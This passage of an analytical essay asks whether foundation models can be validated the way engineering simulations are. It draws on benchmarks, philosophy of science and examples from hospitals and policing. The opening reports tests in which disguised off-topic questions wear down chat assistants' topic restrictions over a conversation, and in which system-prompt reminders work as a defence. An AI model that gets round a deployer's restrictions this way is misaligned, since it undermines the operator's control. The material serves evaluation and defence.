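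Once the human-resources assistant had answered one disguised question, it also refused fewer of the others asked in the same conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 69 percent to 3 percent, and Mistral's fell from 93 percent to 29 percent. A test of single questions would miss this, so a company that expects long conversations should test them.

### Adding a reminder

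Lei and colleagues then tried adding one of two reminders after each user's message. One told the model to disregard the text above and focus on the system prompt, and the other asked it to reduce the question to its simplest form before responding. With the first reminder, Llama-3.3's score in English rose from 54 to 95. It refused 85 percent of disguised questions, up from 4 percent, and still accepted 98 percent of legitimate ones. The score of Qwen-3's 30-billion-parameter version rose from 65 to 92.

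The same sentence made other assistants worse. With the first reminder, Google's Gemma-3 (27B) accepted 37 percent of legitimate English questions, down from 74, and its score fell from 64 to 51. The second reminder also lowered its score. Mistral's model improved in English with the first reminder, but in Chinese its acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 75 percent to 30. A company therefore can't assume that a prompt that confines one model will confine another, or that it will work in another language. Since the prompt is part of what the company is validating, changing it should count as a modification that requires a new test.

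Several features of the test limit what it shows about real deployments. Most off-topic questions from real users are probably not exam questions, and they are less obviously off-topic. For example, someone booking an appointment might ask whether to stop taking a medicine beforehand. The researchers kept a legitimate question only if three annotators all agreed that it was within the assistant's purpose. That makes the scores cleaner but leaves out the borderline questions, which show where a boundary lies. The disguised questions, however, are deliberate attacks, and many assistants will receive few of them. Lei and colleagues also found attacks that worked on the strongest commercial models, so they regard a high score as necessary but not sufficient.

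The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a model that refuses off-topic questions answers legitimate ones correctly. Lei and colleagues cite a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, a topic well within the chatbot's purpose. Keeping a model within its stated use makes validation for that use relevant, but the company still has to do the validation.

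### Do a model's properties follow it into a narrow tool?

Relins and Birks object that confining a general model to one use doesn't make it a narrow model. Its open-ended language, learned bias and fluent justifications are properties of the model, so they carry over into every tool built on it. Relins and Birks warn that a custom interface can make such a tool look purpose-built. They think assessors should treat any tool that uses a general-purpose model as general-purpose AI, however narrow its task. The same applies to a chain of programs in which a general model performs only one step, such as drafting a summary that a later program uses.

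Relins and Birks' strongest example is bias. Suppose a police force uses a language model to summarise incident reports, and the model tends to describe people from one ethnic group as "aggressive" and people from another as "distressed" for the same behaviour. Each sentence might be defensible on its own, and no error rate would reveal the pattern. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues, in which language models that passed standard tests for explicit bias still associated race with criminality and weapons when tested indirectly. These associations also affected the models' later decisions. Putting a narrow interface around a model wouldn't remove such associations.

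The reply is that people validate systems rather than models. Drug A's context of use covers the whole procedure for deciding which participants go home and which stay, and the ISO/IEC draft also covers AI systems, including how their AI and non-AI components interact. A turbulence model also carries its flaws into every calculation, but engineers still use it where those flaws have a small enough effect on the quantity of interest.

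This reply seems right for tools with a fixed set of outputs. If the model for Drug A can only answer "low" or "high", then any bias that affects the decision shows up as a difference in error rates, whether it came from a million web pages or a small hospital dataset. The company can compare how often the model wrongly sends men and women home, although it would need about 300 low-risk participants of each sex to make the same claim about both. Relins and Birks' rule would put this tool in the same category as a chat assistant, which overstates how much the tool differs from a conventional classifier.

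The objection is much stronger when the output is still free text. Relins and Birks argue that there is no settled standard of correctness to test free text against, so narrowing the topic doesn't narrow the range of possible mistakes. A summary of an incident report can omit something important, choose a loaded word or give a minor detail too much weight. Their point that an analysis of a model's bias describes only the version analysed holds for both kinds of tool, and they know of no established basis for deciding how often to repeat the analysis.

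How testable a deployment is depends more on how far it fixes the output and the standard of success than on the choice of model. A police force that uses a language model to extract the date and place from each report can compare the answers with the reports and calculate an error rate. If it uses the same model to summarise the reports, it first needs reviewers who can agree on what a fair summary is. It also has to look for patterns across many summaries, because a reviewer could approve each one individually and still miss a bias across the set.

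## Is generality what makes foundation models different in kind?

People can validate particular uses of a general model, at least when they agree on what a good output is. Many critics still regard general-purpose models as a separate category, to which the old methods of validation no longer apply. This claim of a difference in kind is easy to confuse with the claim that such models are harder and more expensive to validate.

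To validate a model, engineers state what they want to predict, how accurately, and under which conditions. They compare the model with measurements taken under such conditions. For cases they haven't tested, they either argue that the result carries over or attach a warning. Foundation models would be different in kind if nobody could carry out some part of this procedure for them, however much work it took. If the procedure only takes more work, such as marking 1,000 summaries where the ball-drop model took twelve drops, foundation models differ only in degree.

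Critics who doubt that foundation models can be validated mostly point to four features: the models' breadth, no standard of success fixed in advance, no theory that justifies extrapolation, and a domain that changes after validation. If one of these made validation impossible, people could not validate any model that has it, so a single validated model with that feature shows that the feature isn't the explanation.

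### Breadth

One fluid-dynamics code can simulate flow around wings and through arteries and kilns, and engineers validate it separately for each use. Scientific foundation models are also very broad, but UMA's developers could still measure how much worse this interatomic potential does on unfamiliar porous crystals than on catalysts.

A model that does only one task can also fail on many inputs within that task. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, discusses image classifiers, which often score above 90 percent in tests. He cites a study by Alcorn and colleagues in which a classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97 percent of possible poses wrong, labelling an overturned school bus a snowplough and a scooter doing a wheelie a parachute. Buijsman argues that virtually every machine-learning system is unreliable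 over the full range of possible inputs.

He thinks users can still be justified in believing such a system if they judge its reliability on cases close to the one in front of them. Those cases should have similar outputs as well as similar inputs, since a classifier may be good at recognising teapots and bad at recognising printers. One of his examples is software that infers gender from photographs of faces, which was about 99 percent accurate for white men and 65.3 percent accurate for the group on which it did worst. A single accuracy figure for all faces would have been wrong for both groups, so a tool with one task needs a domain of validity too.

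Buijsman also rejects the idea that the designers' intentions should set the range. The developers of GPT-3, an early large language model, probably meant only to build a bigger version of its predecessor, and were surprised by how many language tasks it could do. It would be odd to bar users from relying on the model where it turned out to be accurate just because nobody had planned for it. That seems right as long as somebody has measured the accuracy.

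Breadth does change how much work testing takes and who has a reason to do it. Relins and Birks point out that developers of a narrow tool had to define the task, collect labelled examples and measure errors to build it, so they produced evidence about its accuracy along the way. With a general model, a new application requires only a prompt, and testing becomes optional. Suppose a hospital adopted 50 uses of a language model and tested each as thoroughly as the discharge summaries, at about 83 hours apiece. The testing would take about 4,150 hours of doctors' time, more than two years of full-time work for one doctor. Few hospitals would do this, but it is possible, and a hospital could also adopt fewer uses.

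### What counts as success

Relins and Birks put more weight on a different feature, the lack of a set definition of correctness for free text. They argue that narrow AI could be wrong in ways that were hard to foresee, but "what it meant to be right was never in question", because developers settled that when they defined the task. In free text, people can express the same fact in countless valid ways. A report can also combine correct facts through faulty reasoning and mislead its reader without containing a false statement.

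A model of a falling ball can be validated by comparing its predictions with stopwatch measurements. If every open-ended task lacked a reference like that for checking a foundation model's outputs, foundation models would differ in kind from simulations, because more money wouldn't make the comparison possible.

Mathematical proofs are a counterexample. A mathematician can ask a language model to prove any statement, even if nobody has written down a proof before. If the model writes its proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can test every step against fixed rules, so the mathematician doesn't need to know the model's domain of validity. A model that fails nine times in ten is still useful if the checker catches the failures. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but that is much less work than judging the proof.

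Ordinary mathematics can also provide this kind of independent check. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometry of knots and their algebraic properties. They trained a neural network to predict one algebraic number, the signature, from a knot's geometric measurements. It was right about 78 percent of the time on knots it hadn't seen, against 25 percent for guessing, so there was probably a relationship to find. They then identified the three measurements that most influenced the predictions and combined them into a new quantity, the "natural slope", which they conjectured was related to the signature. A proof then established the result without relying on the network. Duede concludes that a network's opacity matters mainly when people treat its output as the finding, and much less when they treat it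 as a lead.

Computer programs are easier to check than prose, but harder to check fully than formal proofs. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein, who gave general-purpose models programming tasks with automatic tests and found that code that passed was often still unfit for use. Such tests can show that a program returns the right values, but not, for example, that a colleague could maintain it. Relins and Birks infer that a model's success on what evaluators can measure doesn't guarantee success on what they can't. This is a fair warning about code, but it doesn't apply to formal proofs, because a formal proof only has to be valid to count as a proof.

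The standards for narrow tools were also not always as settled as Relins and Birks suggest. They say that an image classifier either names the correct category or doesn't, but the makers of ImageNet had to pick one official label for pictures with several plausible ones. People who deploy a general model can also choose a standard. A hospital can write down what a discharge summary must contain, have two doctors mark the same 100 summaries, and revise the instructions until the doctors mostly agree. It can then measure the model's error rate. If the doctors never agree, the hospital can't validate the model, but it couldn't validate a purpose-built summariser or a junior doctor for the same task either.

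The hard case is a request that nobody described beforehand. Suppose somebody asks an assistant whether to leave a secure job to look after a parent. Nobody has collected a set of similar requests, people may not agree on what good advice would be, and the person asking may not know until they have read the answer. The engineers' procedure can't begin because it needs a stated quantity of interest. Of the four features, only this missing standard stops the procedure completely, and it belongs to the request more than to the model. Nobody can put such requests to a narrow model. People do bring them to general models, so generality and the missing standard usually appear together, which is probably why people blame the generality.

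### No theory to extrapolate with

Engineers can trust a simulation somewhat beyond the conditions it was tested in because they trust the physics inside it. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model will perform on a new task. But there is no such theory for a spam filter or a QSAR regression either, so its absence doesn't distinguish general models from narrow ones.

Generality does separate learned models from older tools. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, explains this by asking why scientists trust their instruments. Some instruments work through a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, that electron frees others, and the resulting charge sets off the detector. This happens whenever the physical conditions are right, whether or not the user knows the theory. Alchemists used litmus to test for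 acids centuries before anyone knew about pH, and Galileo improved his telescopes before anyone could fully explain how lenses bend light.

Other instruments, including simulations, carry out a procedure based on theory. Scientists trust them because they know which principles the procedure implements and when those principles apply. Someone with enough patience could do the same calculation by hand.

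A trained network fits neither description. No physical process ties its output to the world the way heat ties the height of the mercury in a thermometer to the temperature. Anyone with access can inspect the arithmetic, but nobody knows which general rules it amounts to, or where those rules stop working.

Duede doesn't think a good test score can make up for this. Training can produce many networks that score equally well in tests but behave differently in use, a problem called underspecification. In many fields, rare events are also more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test set may miss most kinds of them. His examples are scientific networks, many of them narrow. If he is right, foundation models do differ in kind from simulations, but so do narrow classifiers.

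His conclusion seems too strong for cases like those tested. The margin of error on a held-out test doesn't depend on what rules a model has learned, so the hospital can still use a test on randomly chosen letters to estimate the error rate on future letters from the same source. The argument is much stronger for cases from elsewhere, where an engineer would turn to physics but the user of a network has nothing equivalent.

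Even a simulation built on well-established equations can leave its users in a similar position. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) examines simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. It calls these simulations opaque because modellers don't fully understand why they work where they do. Astronomers have considered using machine learning to speed up the analysis of telescope data. Doboszewski and Elder argue that some of these uses would create extra problems, but because of the simulations rather than the opacity of the networks.

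### A domain that moves

A simulation of a bridge stays the same until somebody edits it. The conditions under which a language model has been tested can change without its user doing anything, for several reasons:

- The developer may replace the model behind a familiar name.
- The company that deploys the model may fine-tune it. Fine-tuned zirconia potentials often got worse on shapes they weren't tuned on.
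- Somebody may give the model a new tool. If a hospital lets its letter summariser look up prescriptions, the summaries start to depend on a database that was never part of the test.
- The model may act as an agent, working through many steps by itself, in which case its actions determine what it meets next.

The last of these resembles the way an interatomic potential's small errors can carry a simulation out of range. As a rough illustration, suppose each action has a 1 percent chance of putting an agent in a situation unlike any in its tests, and that the agent never returns to familiar conditions. After 100 actions, the chance that it is still in familiar conditions is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

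Even a conversation can have this effect. In Lei and colleagues' 2025 test, answering one disguised question cut Llama-3.3's refusals of the others from 69 percent to 3 percent. The model's weights and instructions stayed the same, and the only change was that the input now included its earlier answer.

Simulation codes change too, and some testers treat a modified code as a new one, but an engineer can usually find out what changed. If the developers add a turbulence model, calculations that use the old ones should give the same results as before, and the engineer can check this by rerunning the old test cases. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, observe that researchers keep revising their simulations but that a simulation model is at some point "methodologically stabilized". Fine-tuning a language model can affect its summaries, translations and legal advice all at once,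 because the same weights produce them, so a tester can't tell from a list of changed weights which earlier results still hold.

A narrow model's domain can also move, even if nobody changes the model. Buijsman gives the example of software that forecast demand for products. It worked until the Covid-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks and the forecasts became badly wrong. Fraud detectors had learned to treat a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, but this stopped being a useful sign during the pandemic.

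A moving domain therefore makes validation expire sooner, but validation is still possible. A company that can freeze the model's version, prompt and tools can validate that combination, then requalify it after any change. For an agent, it can test whole runs instead of single answers. By the same arithmetic as for Drug A, about 300 runs without, say, an unauthorised payment would be enough to show that such payments are rare, if the runs start from situations like those in actual use. Validation becomes impossible when a system changes faster than anybody can test it. If a provider updated its model every week, one doctor who needed two weeks to mark the summaries would never catch up, although three doctors could.

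### The case for a difference in kind

Some critics base their argument on how these features combine in practice. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He draws on system safety, an engineering discipline associated with Nancy Leveson of MIT, in which safety is a property of a whole system of equipment, people and procedures, never of one component.

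On this view, a reliable component can be part of a dangerous system, as when somebody uses accurate facial recognition to persecute a minority. An unreliable component, such as an aviation weather forecast that is sometimes wrong, can also be part of a safe system, because pilots get updated measurements and have trained for sudden changes. It follows that nobody can call a language model safe in isolation. The same is true of any other software, which is Leveson's general point, so this part of the argument doesn't single out general-purpose AI.

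The aspect of generality that makes foundation models different in kind is what system-safety engineers call the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what a mechanical engineer can build, but software has no such limit, so designers keep adding functions until they reach the limit of what people can understand. According to Leveson, the worst problems arise when nobody understands what the software should do, or even what it shouldn't. Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case, because nobody fully understands the models and other companies then build products on them. For many safety-critical uses he would choose a simpler model that engineers can analyse.

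His advice is sensible where a simpler model will do the job. The word "oxymoron" is right about models alone but too strong to apply to every system that contains one, as his own example of aviation forecasts shows. In the FDA's example, the maker of Drug B uses an AI model to inspect vials and also has staff measure a sample from each batch. Those measurements would work equally well as a check if the model were general-purpose.

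Relins and Birks argue that checks of this kind often fail for general models. When software gives a police officer a risk score, the officer can add what the software doesn't know about the case. If a language model instead writes a full analysis of the evidence, the officer can find an error only by knowing the right analysis or working it out again, so the model hasn't saved any work. The argument is strong for long analyses, but it doesn't cover tasks where an answer is much easier to check than to produce. A date extracted from a ten-page report takes seconds to verify if the software also marks the sentence it came from.

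Relins and Birks also doubt that calling in experts would help, since nobody yet has experience of resolving these problems in deployment. They want police forces to pause the use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed methods for evaluating it on particular police tasks and reported findings. They call this "a concrete and achievable standard". If it is achievable, the old procedure can still be carried out, and the methods, the results and people with experience are missing. They describe general-purpose AI as a different paradigm, and they are right in the sense that building a tool no longer produces evidence about it. By the stricter test used here, they have shown that the work has not been done, which is a good reason for a police force to wait.

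### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers who stress continuity start from the fact that scientists already rely on calculations nobody can follow. A large simulation has far more steps than a person could check in a lifetime, a problem the philosopher Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity. If being justified in believing a result required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing the results of such simulations.

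Durán and Formanek answer with a theory they call computational reliabilism. It adapts Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Researchers may therefore believe a simulation's results without following its steps, if it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek ask researchers to show that the process is reliable, and they list four sources of reasons to think it is: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. They consider verification and validation strong and expert knowledge rather weak by itself. They developed the theory for simulations but expect much of it to apply to other uses of computers where suitable methods exist, so one can ask which of the four sources are available for a language model.

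Developers can validate a language model for a stated use, but there is no real counterpart to verifying a simulation, because a language model has no written equations to check the program against.

Robustness analysis means comparing several models with different structures to see whether they agree, then looking for the shared feature that explains the agreement. Durán and Formanek cite two simulations by Ajelli and colleagues of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into a grid of cells linked by travel. The two simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. Infections in the grid model reached 5 to 10 percent more of the population, and the researchers could trace this to its assumption that everybody within a cell mixes evenly.

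A user can put the same question to several language models, but their agreement is weaker evidence. Developers train them on overlapping web text, so they may share mistakes, as the AI weather models tended to miss the same events. When they disagree, nobody can trace the disagreement to an assumption as Ajelli and colleagues did. Rewording a question to see whether the answer changes is useful, but it is more like changing a simulation's starting conditions, which isn't robustness analysis in this sense.

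A simulation technique builds up a track record over decades and across many codes. Language models have many users, but each track record covers only one version on one kind of task, and it includes only the failures that somebody noticed. Durán and Formanek themselves warn against using a method with a good record in one domain in a completely different one. The record of deep learning as a whole is even less useful. Duede points out that nobody outside the laboratories sees the countless failed attempts to train a network.

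Experts contribute to a simulation by choosing its assumptions and by knowing what range of results to expect. Nobody chose a language model's assumptions in that way. An experienced doctor using one can still notice that a suggested dose is absurd, but a patient using the same model at home can't.

For a stated use, then, a language model can have good validation and weaker versions of the other three sources, and that may be enough if the stakes are modest. Doboszewski and Elder take a similar position on opaque networks in astronomy. They say astronomers should trust such methods only where other methods check the results independently, and that there is little need to make the networks interpretable there.

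Computational reliabilism has less to offer for open-ended use, because it requires a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. "Asking a language model" has no single reliability, since it covers requests that the model nearly always gets right and requests that it nearly always gets wrong. To apply the theory, someone has to be able to say which requests fall within the range that Buijsman looks for.

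### Human experts

One could object that people are general too. We don't validate a doctor on every illness or define a domain of validity for a lawyer. We trust them because of their training, licences and track records, and perhaps we could trust a language model on the same basis.

Some of this does transfer. A medical licence is a limited claim, since it lets somebody practise medicine but not certify bridges. Junior doctors work under supervision before they work alone, much as an AI model might run in shadow mode before anybody acts on its outputs.

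Licensing also depends on facts about people that may not hold for models. A medical exam covers only a small sample of what a doctor will meet, but examiners can draw conclusions about the rest because human abilities tend to be correlated. Language models' abilities are less reliably correlated, so passing the same exam is weaker evidence of what a model can do outside it.

Human experts also help identify the limits of their own competence. A good family doctor recognises when a case is beyond them and refers the patient to a specialist. The image classifier that mistook a scooter for a parachute assigned high confidence to its answer. That 2019 result is weak evidence about today's assistants because it comes from a narrow model, but somebody would have to show that an assistant recognises its own limits before users could depend on it to do so.

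Philosophers have argued for a deeper difference between trusting people and relying on things. Duede notes that an expert's reliability depends on having good reasons for what they claim, while a thermometer needs no reasons. On traditional accounts, trusting somebody also involves believing that they have your interests at heart, which makes no sense for an instrument. Duede argues that deep learning belongs in neither category, because scientists don't relate to a network's calculations as they do to a colleague's reasoning. A language model can write out reasons when asked, but Relins and Birks cite research by Turpin and colleagues in which such explanations often didn't reflect what had determined the answer. People also give false accounts of their own reasons, so this difference may be a matter of degree.

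Accountability is harder to treat as a matter of degree. Koskinen's *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* starts from the widely held view that scientists who depend on each other's work need to trust each other, and that it only makes sense to trust agents who can be held accountable for their actions. AI applications aren't such agents. A surgeon can lose their licence for misleading a patient, and a patient who knows this has some reason to believe the surgeon.

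A hospital or a developer can be held accountable in the model's place, as an employer is for its staff. That gives them a motive to test the model and gives an injured patient somebody to sue, but the hospital would still need evidence that the model's next answer is right. It could start the model on routine letters, have doctors check every one, and widen its duties as its record improved, as it would with a new colleague. Each widening would then be a validation for a stated use. Unlike a colleague, the model would need at least some retesting whenever the developer released a new version.
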